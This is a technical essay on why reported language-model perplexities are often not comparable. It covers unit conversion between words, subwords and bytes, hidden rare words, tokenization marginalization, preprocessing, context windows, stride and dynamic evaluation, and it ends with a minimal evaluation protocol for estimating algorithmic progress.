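**Loss and length from different versions of the text.** The WikiText-2 file that Krause and colleagues used has 1,256,449 bytes, with unknown-word symbols in place of rare words. *Perplexity Code* (2025), a blog post, gives the length of the version with the rare words restored as 1,289,979 characters after joining the lines with spaces, which is 2.7% more. Combining Krause and colleagues' 1.2649 bits per byte with the longer text would turn their perplexity of 88.8 into 100. This error shows up as a ratio of 5.25 bytes per word instead of 5.12.

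Researchers can also compute a model's loss on cleaned-up text and divide it by a count from the original file, as Megatron-LM did. This is legitimate if the cleaning is reversible and every model's loss is divided by the same count. The loss then covers the same content, and the original length only sets the scale.

**End-of-line symbols.** The standard version of Penn Treebank marks each line break with a symbol that models have to predict. The symbol must be in both the total loss and the word count, or in neither. If a text has one such symbol for every 20 words, and the total includes the loss on the symbols but the count leaves them out, the loss per word is 5% too high and a perplexity of 60 becomes 74. A reader can tell which convention a published count follows by counting the words in the public file with and without one symbol per line. Line breaks need the same consistent treatment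 in a byte count, and *MambaByte* states that its counts include them.

**Characters and bytes.** English text has nearly as many characters as bytes. The 100 million bytes of enwik8 contain 99.6 million characters, so confusing the two changes the score by only 0.4%. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, Arabic takes about two bytes per character, and Chinese, Japanese, Korean and the Devanagari script of Hindi take about three, as *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) notes. A score of 3 bits per character on a Chinese text is about 1 bit per byte, so labelling it as 3 bits per byte would make the model look three times as bad as it is.

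When a text has one byte per character, its bits per character and bits per byte are equal. Skeptric's tutorial correctly calculates 0.836 bits per character for a short English text of this kind, but then divides by 8 and reports 0.104 bits per byte. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) measured Qwen3 models on English news articles and a papal encyclical that appeared after the models' release. The models scored between 0.56 and 0.80 bits per byte, while the compression program gzip needed about 3. A score near 0.1 bits per byte on ordinary prose therefore suggests an arithmetic error or a model that has memorised the text.

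The correct perplexity for a test set of many documents comes from adding up all their losses, dividing by the total number of tokens and exponentiating the result. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large collection of text for training and testing, pools its datasets by size for this reason instead of averaging their perplexities. Suppose two equally long documents have losses of 2 and 4 nats per token, so their perplexities are 7.4 and 54.6. The average of the two perplexities is 31, but the correct figure is exp(3), or 20.1.

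If the documents are equally long, averaging their perplexities can only raise the score, but if their lengths differ, it can also lower it. For example, if the harder document makes up 95% of the tokens, the correct perplexity is 49, which is above the average. A reported perplexity that differs from the exponential of the reported loss may be the result of this error. Readers can then recover the correct total only if the paper lists each document's loss and length.

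### What a paper needs to report

The most useful single number is the total loss in nats on a named version of a public test file. Anyone can download the file, count its bytes or words, and calculate the score in any unit. Papers rarely give the total, but the following details serve the same purpose:

- the loss or perplexity, with the unit it refers to and, for a loss, the base of the logarithm
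- the number of tokens that the model predicted, and the tokenizer
- the number of words or bytes used as the denominator, and the version of the text it comes from
- whether the loss and the count both include end-of-line symbols
- whether the average is over all tokens or over documents

These details are enough to convert the units, but not to make two scores fully comparable. The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* says readers must also know the preprocessing, vocabulary size and context length before comparing perplexities.

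When a paper leaves out the token count, readers can often recover it by running the public tokenizer on the public test file. The unit of the score is harder to establish. A vocabulary of 267,735 on WikiText-103 indicates a word-level model, whose score needs no conversion. For a subword model, the label "token-level", which Ho and colleagues use for the scores they collected, is ambiguous because it could describe either of Megatron-LM's scores.

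Other scores in the same paper sometimes indicate whether it reports perplexity per word or per subword. The smallest GPT-2 has a word-level perplexity of 37.5 on WikiText-103, which at 1.10 subwords per word corresponds to about 27 per subword. If the paper lists 27 from its own evaluation of this model, without further training, it probably divides by subwords, although a change in context or preprocessing can also move the score.

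A perplexity of 10 reported for a subword model on WikiText-103 could already be per word, or it could be per token and correspond to 12.6 per word. If the model's weights are public, scoring it again is better than guessing. Otherwise, an analyst can run the regression with both values. If the estimated rate of progress barely changes, the ambiguity does not matter.

Another option is to leave out all unclear scores, but this can introduce bias if the papers that omit these details tend to describe unusually good or bad models for their date and size. Treating every unclear score as word-level is riskier because it could cause measurement drift. Scores from older word-level models would stay correct, but any subword scores among the newer ones would be too low.

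## Tokenizer differences that conversion does not remove

Conversion divides the total loss by a new length but leaves the total unchanged, and totals can differ for reasons unrelated to how well two models predict text. A model with a fixed word list never has to predict the spelling of a rare word. The same text can also be split into subwords in several ways, and the usual score for a subword model counts only one of them. The tokenizer also affects what a model learns, and any resulting gain is real progress.

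### Closed vocabularies

On the standard versions of Penn Treebank and WikiText, a word-level model only has to predict the unknown-word symbol in place of a rare word. To predict the original text, it would also have to identify the hidden word:

p(word) = p(symbol) × p(word | symbol)

−ln p(word) = −ln p(symbol) − ln p(word | symbol)

The reported score includes −ln p(symbol) but omits −ln p(word | symbol). Changing the denominator cannot recover the missing term, because the model never computed it.

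In the lighthouse example, the word-level model gave "lighthouse" a probability of 0.001, and its perplexity on the sentence was 26.6. If "lighthouse" is instead outside the vocabulary, an unknown-word symbol replaces it. If the model gives that symbol a probability of 0.05, the loss at that position falls from 6.91 nats to 3.00, and the perplexity falls to 10. The 3.91-nat difference is the loss from distinguishing "lighthouse" from all the other rare words. However, the symbol also removes context that helps predict "keeper". If the probability of "keeper" therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the total loss returns to 13.12 nats.

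Over a whole test set, the omitted loss per word is the share of hidden words multiplied by the average loss from identifying one. That average has to be assumed, but some evidence limits it. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, trained a model on English news and recorded its loss on words that recur within a document. On Wikipedia, words made of several tokens had an average loss of 17.8 nats at their first appearance and 5.6 when they recurred in the same tokens. On news, the figures were 12.2 and 4.1. These averages are somewhat high for this purpose because they include unusual ways of splitting the words, and about 3 nats of each would come from predicting the symbol anyway. For comparison, the WikiText-103 vocabulary has about 234,000 more words than WikiText-2's, and guessing uniformly among those extra words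 gives a loss of 12.4 nats.

The table shows the omitted loss in nats per word if identifying a hidden word takes 4, 8 or 12 nats. The number in brackets is the factor by which perplexity would rise.

| | Hidden words | 4 nats each | 8 nats each | 12 nats each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 4.8% | 0.19 (1.21) | 0.38 (1.47) | 0.58 (1.78) |
| WikiText-2 | 2.6% | 0.10 (1.11) | 0.21 (1.23) | 0.31 (1.37) |
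| WikiText-103 | 0.4% | 0.02 (1.02) | 0.03 (1.03) | 0.05 (1.05) |

If each restored rare word adds 8 nats of loss, a perplexity of 60 on Penn Treebank corresponds to about 88 on the text with those words restored. This ignores how much the restored words would help a model predict the words around them. On WikiText-103, the difference is small enough to ignore for most purposes.

Whether this biases the estimated rate of progress depends on which file each model was scored on. If every model on a benchmark predicts the same file with the same symbols, the omission is similar for all of them, and the benchmark's constants absorb most of it. But if newer models are scored on the restored text and older ones on the text with symbols, the older scores are too low by comparison, and the regression understates progress. If models improve by 0.1 nats a year, the 0.38 nats on Penn Treebank equal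 almost four years of progress.

Unconverted subword scores are wrong in the opposite direction. At 1.10 subwords per word, the unconverted loss of a model with a word-level perplexity of 60 is 0.37 nats too low. On Penn Treebank, the two errors could almost cancel.

An analyst who has the original text can estimate the missing loss by adding a small character-level model that spells each hidden word. The sum of the two models' losses is a valid score on the full text. If the spelling model is crude, the sum is an upper bound on the loss the word-level model could have achieved with a better spelling model.

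### One text, many tokenizations

A subword vocabulary allows many ways to write a given text, while a closed word vocabulary allows only one. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary with the tokens a, ab, b, c, ca and cab, which can encode "cab" as cab, ca + b, c + ab or c + a + b. The tokenizer always produces the same one, and the model is trained only on that one, but it still assigns the others some probability. The model's probability for the string is the sum over all four. The usual score counts only the tokenizer's encoding, so it can overstate the loss but never understate it.

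The number of ways to tokenize a text grows exponentially with its length. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) shows that computing the exact sum of a model's probabilities over all of them is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Researchers therefore estimate the sum by importance sampling. They draw tokenizations at random from a simpler distribution, divide the model's probability for each by the probability of drawing it, and average the results.

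When Cao and Rimell used 128 sampled tokenizations per document, their model's word-level perplexity fell from 22.62 to 22.56 on held-out news and from 60.22 to 59.71 on Wikipedia. The largest reduction in perplexity was 1.9%, on abstracts of scientific papers. The same changes are smaller as percentages of the loss. A 1.9% cut from a perplexity of 179 lowers the loss by about 0.4%.

Chirkova and colleagues report the gap as a percentage of the loss. They tested the smallest GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters, and used the models themselves to guide the sampling. In most cases the gap was below 0.5%. For GPT-2 it was 0.45% on Wikipedia, 0.30% on news, 1.6% on Twitter posts and 2.0% on transcribed speeches. Long, rare words seem to cause much of it. In the Wikipedia text, the sampling method gave the default tokenization a probability above 0.999 for 90% of words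 and below 0.5 for only 0.7%, such as "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic".

These estimates of the gap may be too low. In *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) compared importance sampling with a method that can only underestimate the sum. This method adds up the model's probabilities for every tokenization that splits one token of the default in two, plus random others without repeats. With the same number of samples, importance sampling still gave a lower figure in 52% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and task. But their texts were short answers and translations, and their importance sampler was not the one Chirkova and colleagues used, which came close to the exact sum on short sentences. They also confirmed that most of the probability belongs to the default tokenization, which limits how large the gap can be.

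Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, tested a different correction on Penn Treebank and WikiText. They removed the probability that a model assigns to token sequences its tokenizer can never produce, then rescaled the rest, either at every step or over whole strings. The better version cut the loss by about 0.5% to 1% for GPT-2 and Llama models.

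The table converts some of these results to nats per word. The conversions are approximate because the studies count words differently.

| Correction | Model | Test text | Reported change | Nats per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summing | News model | News | Perplexity 22.62 to 22.56 | 0.003 |
| Summing | News model | Wikipedia | Perplexity 60.22 to 59.71 | 0.009 |
| Summing | GPT-2 small | Wikipedia | 1.1076 to 1.1026 bits per character | 0.018 |
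| Rescaling | GPT-2 small | WikiText | 369.2 to 367.0 bits per string | 0.028 |
| Rescaling | Llama 3.1 8B | WikiText | 248.2 to 245.8 bits per string | 0.031 |
| Rescaling | GPT-2 small | Penn Treebank | 201.0 to 199.1 bits per string | 0.060 |
| Rescaling | Llama 3.1 8B | Penn Treebank | 161.5 to 160.1 bits per string | 0.045 |

For estimating the rate of progress, how much the correction differs between models matters more than its size. GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 are five years apart, and their corrections differ by 0.003 nats on WikiText and 0.015 nats on Penn Treebank, so the error shows no sign of a trend large enough to matter among subword models. Comparisons between word-level and subword models could be off by 0.02 to 0.06 nats, because only subword models have this error. That is equivalent to two to seven months of progress, and it makes the newer models look slightly worse than they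 are.

Alternative tokenizations cause more trouble when someone needs a separate probability for each byte, for example to compare a token model with a byte model position by position. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) describes a conversion that takes little compute. It calculates the probability of a token's first byte exactly, by adding up the probabilities of all tokens that start with that byte. For later bytes, it keeps only the tokens that match the text so far and are long enough to continue. If the text so far is "is", the method drops the complete token "is" and shares its probability among longer tokens such as "isu" and "isk". Avoiding this error requires another run of the model. The total loss on a text doesn't require this conversion because it is the sum of the token losses.

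### Real gains from a better tokenizer

What a model learns depends on how its text is split into tokens. Cao and Rimell found that when a word was repeated in Wikipedia text with the same tokens, the model's loss on it averaged 3.6 nats. When the word was repeated with different tokens, the loss averaged 16.5 nats, more than the 7.8 nats for its first occurrence. The model had learned to copy tokens and largely failed to recognise the same word when it was split differently. A tokenizer that splits words consistently can therefore help a model predict text, and a correct conversion should leave that benefit in the score.

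Which tokenizer gives the lower loss, and by how much, depends on what else is held fixed. The October 2026 paper *Byte Language Models* compares transformers that read single bytes with transformers that use a vocabulary of 49,152 subwords, and scores both in bits per byte. The byte models had lower loss when both kinds had the same number of parameters, but the subword models had lower loss when both were trained with the same compute.

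Both results arise because a typical subword covers about four bytes, so a byte model takes about four times as many steps through the same text and uses more computation per parameter. When the researchers ran the text through the subword models' layers four times, most of the gap at equal model size disappeared. The byte models also had advantages that the subword models did not, including a training method in which they initially predict four bytes at a time, so the comparison is between two training recipes as well as two tokenizers.

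The extra steps also change how the loss is spread over the text. The one-billion-parameter byte model had a loss below 0.1 bits on 57% of bytes, compared with 16% for the subword model, whose loss the researchers divided evenly among the bytes of each token. When they averaged the byte model's losses over the same spans, the two distributions nearly matched. Large differences in loss per token can thus come almost entirely from how a tokenizer groups the text, even when the loss per byte is similar.

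Whether a switch from subwords to bytes counts as progress depends on the comparison. In these experiments, the switch lowered the loss of a model of a given size but raised the compute needed to reach a given loss. Ho and colleagues define progress as needing less compute for the same loss, but their equation takes the number of parameters and the number of training tokens as inputs. Switching to bytes on the same text multiplies the token count by about four. With their data exponent of 0.04, this cuts the data term of the loss by 5.4%, and any further improvement counts as algorithmic progress. Switching from words to subwords adds only about 10% to the token count, which cuts the data term by 0.4%, so nearly all of any real gain would count as algorithmic progress.

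### The 30% drop from switching to subwords

Ho and colleagues list the move from words to subwords as one source of variation in their data. Citing *Language Models with Transformers* (Wang, Li and Smola, 2019), they note that this move can cut perplexity by about 30% with the same architecture, which may exaggerate the progress made around the time of the first GPT models.

Wang and colleagues retrained a leading LSTM of the time with two subword vocabularies, one of about 30,000 word pieces from Google's BERT and one of about 40,000 from OpenAI's first GPT. They report that perplexity on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 was 17.8 points lower than the word-level original with the BERT vocabulary and 10.6 points lower with the GPT vocabulary.

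The reductions are averages over the two benchmarks. With the BERT vocabulary, the LSTM had perplexities of 38.04 and 42.25, an average of 40.1. With the GPT vocabulary, it had perplexities of 44.92 and 49.77, an average of 47.3. Adding each reduction back to its average gives 57.9, which must be the word-level model's average. The reductions are therefore 31% for BERT and 18% for GPT, so the 30% figure refers to the BERT vocabulary.

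The new scores are perplexities per subword and the old ones are per word, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the two are not comparable. They don't give the number of subwords per word, so an exact conversion is impossible, but the table shows the results for several plausible ratios. The percentages are changes from the word-level average of 57.9.

| Subwords per word | BERT vocabulary, per word | Change | GPT vocabulary, per word | Change |
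|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 40.1 | −31% | 47.3 | −18% |
| 1.05 | 48.3 | −17% | 57.4 | −1% |
| 1.10 | 58.1 | 0% | 69.6 | +20% |
| 1.15 | 69.9 | +21% | 84.4 | +46% |

If the tokenizers produce 1.10 subwords per word, as Megatron-LM's does on WikiText-103, the improvement with the BERT vocabulary comes entirely from measuring perplexity per subword instead of per word, and the GPT vocabulary makes the model worse. The true ratios could be lower, because Penn Treebank contains only 10,000 common words, and a subword tokenizer can probably keep most of them whole. They could also be higher if the tokenizer splits the unknown-word symbol into several pieces, so the experiment can't show whether subwords helped this LSTM.

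In the same paper, mixing units reverses a ranking. Its best model scores 20.42 per subword on WikiText-103, while OpenAI's GPT-2 model with 762 million parameters scores 22.05 per word. Wang and colleagues conclude that their model is better, and they consider the comparison fair because both models use subwords. At 1.10 subwords per word, 20.42 per subword becomes 27.6 per word, which is worse than both the 22.05 and the 26.37 of a GPT-2 model with fewer parameters than theirs. Ho and colleagues exclude models found by automated architecture search, as this one was, so the score should not be in their regression.

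The 30% figure is better evidence of how large a unit error can be than of how much subwords help. A 31% drop in perplexity is 0.37 nats, or between three and four years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate. They are right to treat it as a possible distortion, but converting to a common unit could remove most or all of it, which would not happen if it were a real benefit of subwords.

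### The vocabulary-size check

Ho and colleagues tested whether differences in tokenization affect their result by adding a term to the predicted loss:

loss = parameter term + data term + γ × ln(vocabulary size)

The logarithm is a natural choice because a model that guesses at random among V tokens has a loss of ln V. In the March 2024 version of the paper, adding the term changed the median doubling time from 8.4 to 8.0 months and widened the 95% interval from 4.5–14.3 months to 4.0–17.1 months. The error on held-out models was 0.0486 both with and without the term. Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that tokenization does not substantially change their results.

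Their reason is that most models within each benchmark have nearly the same vocabulary, typically about 10,000 tokens for Penn Treebank, 22,000 for WikiText-2 and 268,000 for WikiText-103. This is partly reassuring, because if most models use the benchmark's own word list, unit errors affect only a minority of the scores.

But the same uniformity makes the check weak. When all models on a benchmark share a vocabulary, the new term is constant for that benchmark and acts like an irreducible loss. The check then largely repeats the one in which Ho and colleagues estimated an irreducible loss directly and obtained 8.8 months. Only the few models with unusual vocabularies can reveal an effect of tokenization. Those are probably the newer and larger subword models, which also strongly influence the estimated trend.

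Vocabulary size is also a poor measure of how finely a tokenizer cuts text. If a model switches from words to 50,000 subwords, its vocabulary shrinks to about a fifth of its size on WikiText-103 but becomes five times as large on Penn Treebank, whose word list is short because the corpus replaces rare words with a placeholder. In both cases the tokens become shorter and the loss per token falls, so fitting the change would take a positive γ on WikiText-103 and a negative γ on Penn Treebank. With one γ for all benchmarks, these opposite effects would offset each other, and the estimated γ could be close to zero even if the unit error were large on both.

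A model's vocabulary size does not indicate whether its perplexity is measured per word or per subword token. A vocabulary-size term would therefore adjust the word-level perplexities of GPT-2 and Megatron-LM in the same way as unconverted subword scores, although the word-level perplexities need no adjustment.

Changing the unit from subwords to words multiplies the loss, so adding a constant term cannot correct for it across models with different losses. At 1.10 subwords per word, the loss per word exceeds the loss per subword by 0.37 nats for the LSTM that Wang and colleagues started from and by 0.22 nats for the largest Megatron-LM. A constant that fits one of these models is therefore off by 0.15 nats for the other, which is equivalent to about a year and a half of progress.

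A better check would multiply the predicted loss per word by the number of words per scored unit. That number would be 1 for every word-level score, including converted ones, and about 0.91 for an unconverted score from a tokenizer like Megatron-LM's.

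## Matching preprocessing, context length and scoring window

One model can get different scores on the same text, even in the same unit, because researchers choose how to prepare the text, how much of it the model sees before each prediction, and whether the model may keep learning as it reads. One of these choices can change the loss by as much as a year or two of progress would, at the rate of 0.1 nats a year that Ho and colleagues estimate.

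### Reversing the preprocessing

The standard WikiText files contain unknown-word symbols, split contractions, and spaces before commas and full stops. These conventions add little to the perplexity of a model trained on the benchmark's own training files, because it has learned them, but a model trained on web pages has rarely seen them. According to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the unknown-word symbol occurred only 26 times in the 40 billion bytes of GPT-2's training text.

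GPT-2's developers therefore wrote "de-tokenizers", programs that remove as many of these artefacts as possible before scoring. The programs are invertible, so the scores still apply to the original text. De-tokenizing lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points.

Ho and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about 10% on WikiText-103, but the GPT-2 paper gives only a range of 2.5 to 5 perplexity points and doesn't break it down by benchmark or model size. For the largest GPT-2, which scores 17.48 on WikiText-103, that range is a cut of 13% to 22%, or 0.13 to 0.25 nats. For the smallest, which scores 37.50, it is 6% to 12%, or 0.06 to 0.13 nats. So 10% is reasonable for a small model but may be too low for a large one.

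Before GPT-2, most models were trained and tested on the same processed files, so the problem rarely arose. Practice has varied since then. For example, the code in Hugging Face's guide tests GPT-2 on the version of WikiText-2 with the rare words restored but doesn't correct the spacing. Leaving the artefacts in penalises only the pretrained models, which are mostly newer, so it makes progress look slower than it was.

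A paper that reversed the preprocessing usually mentions a de-tokenizer or an invertible transformation. The word "raw" in a WikiText file name is weaker evidence of this, because the raw files restore rare words but keep the detached punctuation.

### Why the first tokens in a window cost more

A transformer can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so an evaluator has to cut a long test text into windows. The first token in each window has no context, and each later token has only the tokens before it in that window. If a surname appeared ten times in the previous window, the model can't use those mentions to predict it. Press, Smith and Lewis (2020), in *Shortformer*, call this shortage of context the "early token curse". About 94% of tokens have more than 64 others before them when windows are 1,024 tokens long, but only about half do when windows are 128 tokens long.

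*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that loss falls as a power law with a token's position in a 1,024-token window. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) adds a constant, the level at which the curve flattens out. The decline partly reflects language itself, because uncertainty about the next token falls as more of the preceding text is known. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) treat this fall as a basic statistic of a corpus in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*.

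Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, fitted the same kind of curve to versions of Meta's Llama 2 that they had trained further on long sequences. With c for the context length,

loss = (α / c)^β + γ

The constant γ is the loss that would remain with unlimited context. For the model with 70 billion parameters, 2^(−β) is about 0.7, so each doubling of the context reduces the loss above γ by about 30%. Larger models had a higher β, so each doubling removed a larger share of that loss.

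Training on longer windows does not always improve a model's predictions. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) describes small GPT-2-style models trained on 200 to 750 million tokens of web text. For each amount of data, there was a best context length, beyond which the loss on held-out text rose, and the best length increased with the amount of data.

Recurrent networks, which dominated until about 2018, had no windows at test time. Researchers typically fed them the whole test text in order (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018, *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*), so every prediction could in principle draw on all the text before it. In practice, the LSTM tested in that paper used about 200 tokens. Cutting its context to the last 150 tokens on Penn Treebank, or the last 250 on WikiText-2, raised perplexity by only 1%. This held across different network sizes and training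 settings.

*The Context Length Observation*, a blog post, lists the context lengths of OpenAI's models as 512 tokens in 2018, 1,024 in 2019, 2,048 in 2020, 4,096 in 2022 and up to 128,000 in 2023. Most of that growth can't improve a WikiText score much, because the 60 test articles average about 4,100 words, so a very long window mostly adds articles on other subjects.

Papers call the context length "sequence length", "block size" or "context window", and sometimes give different values for training and testing. In papers on recurrent networks, the number of steps for "truncated backpropagation" is easy to mistake for a context length. This number limits how far back gradients are propagated during training, but the network can still carry information from earlier text when it is scored.

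### Stride

An evaluator can reduce the early token curse by overlapping the windows. The window moves forward by a fixed stride, and only the new tokens at each position count towards the loss. With a window of 1,024 tokens and a stride of 512, every token after the first window has at least 512 tokens of context before it. A stride of 1 gives every prediction the fullest context but requires running the model once per token.

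Press and colleagues trained the same transformer design with eight window lengths on WikiText-103 and scored each model on the validation articles both ways. The last column is the difference in loss.

| Window (tokens) | Perplexity, no overlap | Perplexity, stride 1 | Difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 35.37 | 24.98 | 0.35 |
| 64 | 28.03 | 21.47 | 0.27 |
| 128 | 23.81 | 19.76 | 0.19 |
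| 256 | 21.45 | 18.86 | 0.13 |
| 512 | 20.10 | 18.41 | 0.09 |
| 1,024 | 19.11 | 17.97 | 0.06 |
| 1,536 | 19.05 | 18.14 | 0.05 |
| 3,072 | 18.65 | 17.92 | 0.04 |

When windows don't overlap, lengthening them from 128 to 3,072 tokens appears to lower the loss by 0.24 nats. With a stride of 1, the reduction is only 0.10 nats, so more than half of the apparent benefit came from having fewer window starts. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) reports a similar effect for ALiBi, a technique that lets a transformer read longer inputs than it was trained on. Perplexity improved on longer inputs largely because fewer tokens fell near the start of a window.

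Between windows of 64 and 1,024 tokens, the difference shrinks by about 30% with each doubling, the same rate that Xiong and colleagues found for their largest model. A power law would produce this pattern. If the loss at position t is (α / t)^β + γ, the average over a whole window of c tokens is approximately

average loss = (α / c)^β / (1 − β) + γ

With β near 0.5, scoring without overlap roughly doubles the part of the loss that context can reduce.

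The last column of the table can't be used to correct old scores, because the difference depends on the model. Hugging Face reports a perplexity of 19.44 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2 with non-overlapping 1,024-token windows, and 16.44 with a stride of 512. The difference is 0.17 nats per token, nearly three times the table's difference for the same window, even though the stride was much longer than the table's. The likely reason is that GPT-2's developers had removed Wikipedia from its training data, so the model has to pick up the file's style and odd spacing from the context, which it loses at the start of each window.

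Ho and colleagues, citing the Hugging Face guide, say that larger strides raise perplexity by only about 10% at realistic settings, but the two scores above differ by 18%. Having no overlap is the extreme case, but it is common. The standard code in EleutherAI's evaluation harness, which Ho and colleagues used to score 25 models themselves, cuts text into non-overlapping windows. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* points out that this favours models with longer windows.

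Ho and colleagues think strides grew as models did, because small strides take a lot of compute with a large model. That would make newer scores slightly too high, though longer windows reduce the penalty. Transformers also look worse in comparisons with recurrent networks, which didn't lose context at the start of each window. These two experiments suggest that a transformer with a window of 1,024 tokens or more scores 0.04 to 0.17 nats worse without overlap than with nearly full context. Differences in stride therefore probably make progress since the LSTM era look slower than it was, unless the older transformers in the data had much shorter windows.

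Some papers use "overlap" for the stride, which is how far the window moves at each step. *Megatron-LM* describes "overlapping evaluation" with an overlap of 32, and *GLM* (2021) uses the same term with a value of 256. Both numbers are strides, and the actual overlap is the rest of the window. If a paper on a transformer doesn't mention a stride or a sliding window, the model was most likely scored without overlap.

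### Caches and dynamic evaluation

Some researchers let a model adapt to the test text while scoring it. A neural cache stores each word the model has passed, together with the network's internal state at that point. When a similar state recurs, the cache raises the probability of the stored word. Dynamic evaluation instead trains the model on each stretch of text after scoring it, before moving to the next.

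Both methods are fair, because the model always predicts a token before it learns from it. But scoring a model that adapts is a different procedure from scoring a fixed one, and it takes more computation at test time. The table shows perplexities with and without dynamic evaluation. The first three rows come from *genCNN* (2015), which proposes a convolutional language model, and the last from *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019). Transformer-XL is a transformer that carries information over from one window to the next.

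| Model | Benchmark | Fixed | Dynamic | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Penn Treebank | 124.7 | 123.2 | 0.01 |
| LSTM | Penn Treebank | 126 | 117 | 0.07 |
| genCNN | Penn Treebank | 116.4 | 106.3 | 0.09 |
| Transformer-XL | WikiText-103 | 18.1 | 16.4 | 0.10 |

On WikiText-2, *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017) found that dynamic evaluation helped significantly more than a cache. Both methods make up for a model's short memory. Khandelwal and colleagues found that their LSTM relied on the cache to copy words from further back in the text than it used well by itself. A modern transformer with a long context can look those words up directly.

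Adaptation was common in the 2010s and seems to have become rarer as researchers turned to large pretrained models. OpenAI's researchers, for example, did not train GPT-2 on the benchmarks for any of their results. Comparing an adapted LSTM with an unadapted transformer again makes progress look too slow. Ho and colleagues excluded cache models but do not list dynamic evaluation among their exclusions. They expect adaptation to act mostly as noise and warn that it could inflate their estimate of progress if it improved over time. If adaptation instead became rarer, their estimate would be biased downward.

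This setting is the easiest to detect. Papers usually report the adapted score in its own row or column, labelled "dynamic", "dynamic eval" or "cache", next to the fixed score. An analyst should use the fixed score. The label may be missing from a paper's abstract or from another paper's table of earlier records, so an analyst who copies the best number from either place may take the adapted score by mistake.

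### How much of the trend comes from longer contexts

Ho and colleagues' regression has no term for context length. If newer models are scored with more context, the year terms absorb most of the benefit. The researchers made a rough calculation of its size:

1. They took the curve that Xiong and colleagues had fitted to the Llama 2 models, which gives the loss at any context length.
2. They took ballpark figures for typical context lengths in each year from data published in 2023.
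3. Putting these lengths into the curve gave the yearly fall in loss from longer contexts alone, for example a few percent a year.
4. They divided this by the yearly fall in loss that they attribute to algorithmic progress.

Ho and colleagues estimate that longer contexts typically account for between 10% and 60% of a year's progress. They got similar results when they repeated the calculation with the power law from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. If a year of progress lowers loss by 0.1 nats, longer contexts would account for 0.01 to 0.06 nats of that. They stress that the result depends on how quickly context lengths grew.

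The models that Press and colleagues trained allow a rough check on WikiText itself. With a stride of 1, lengthening the window from 256 to 512 tokens lowers the loss by 0.024 nats, and going from 512 to 1,024 lowers it by another 0.024. With non-overlapping windows, the same two steps lower it by 0.065 and 0.050 nats. If the window doubles every year, as OpenAI's did from 2018 to 2020, longer contexts would account for about a quarter of a year's progress with a stride of 1 and half to two thirds without overlap. The estimate of 10 to 60% is therefore plausible for those years, but its upper end may come largely from tokens at the start of each window, which the model predicts with little context.

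It is less plausible as an average for 2012 to 2023, because most of the effect on these benchmarks probably fell in the years around the switch to transformers. Recurrent networks already had the full text available, and nothing here suggests that the 200 tokens they used grew much from year to year. The models in the table gained only 0.003 nats when the context went from 1,024 to 3,072 tokens with a stride of 1. Xiong and colleagues' much larger models kept improving up to 32,768 tokens, but few WikiText articles are close to that long.

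Whether to remove the effect of longer context depends on what the rate of progress is supposed to measure. Longer context is a real ability, and better algorithms made it practical. Ho and colleagues mention FlashAttention, a faster and less memory-intensive way to compute how tokens in a window relate to each other, and suggest that context may have been an important dimension of progress. On this view, a model that predicts better because it can read more is a better model. But someone who wants to know how much more a newer model gets out of the same evidence has to give both models the same amount of text. This removes the benefit of longer context from the estimate and lengthens the doubling time.

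One way to divide the effect is by the source of the limit. An LSTM that doesn't use context beyond 200 tokens has a weakness that its score should reflect. But if an evaluator gives a model shorter windows than it can handle, or windows that don't overlap, the evaluation causes the extra loss, which should be removed.

However, the usual formula for training compute, 6 × N × D, leaves out the work of relating tokens to each other, which grows with the context window. Press and colleagues' model trained at 28,100 tokens per second with windows of 256 tokens and at 13,900 with windows of 3,072, so the longer window took about twice the computing time for the same formula value. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, going from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens reduced the training speed by only 17%. An efficiency estimate that counts the lower loss from longer context but not the extra compute is too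 high, especially for small models.

Perplexity also misses part of the benefit of longer context, so a progress estimate that includes the perplexity gain from longer context still understates its value. *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context* (2024) shows that models trained on two different data mixtures can have similar loss but differ substantially in how well they retrieve a detail from a long document.

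### A minimal protocol

If both models can be run, the following steps make their scores comparable:

1. **Use one version of the test text.** For pretrained models, reverse the preprocessing with an invertible program, and check that inverting it reproduces the file exactly. A model trained on the processed files should read them as they are. If one file hides rare words and the other shows them, the scores need a separate correction.
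2. **Set the context in words or bytes.** A limit of 1,024 tokens is 1,024 words for a word-level model and about 930 for a tokenizer like Megatron-LM's. For a byte-level model it is only about 200 words.
3. **Use a small stride.** Halve it until the loss changes by less than 0.01 nats. Press and colleagues found that a stride of 512 did as well as a stride of 1 with a window of 3,072, and *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text* (2024) keeps the stride below 1% of the window so that nearly all tokens have similar amounts of context. At Megatron-LM's stride of 32, the WikiText-103 test set takes about 8,400 runs.
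4. **Treat article boundaries alike.** Either let the window run on from one article into the next for both models, or restart it for both.
5. **Keep the model fixed.** Turn off caches and don't train on the test text.
6. **Count every token once.** The number of scored tokens should match the number in the file, apart from the very first, which some software skips.
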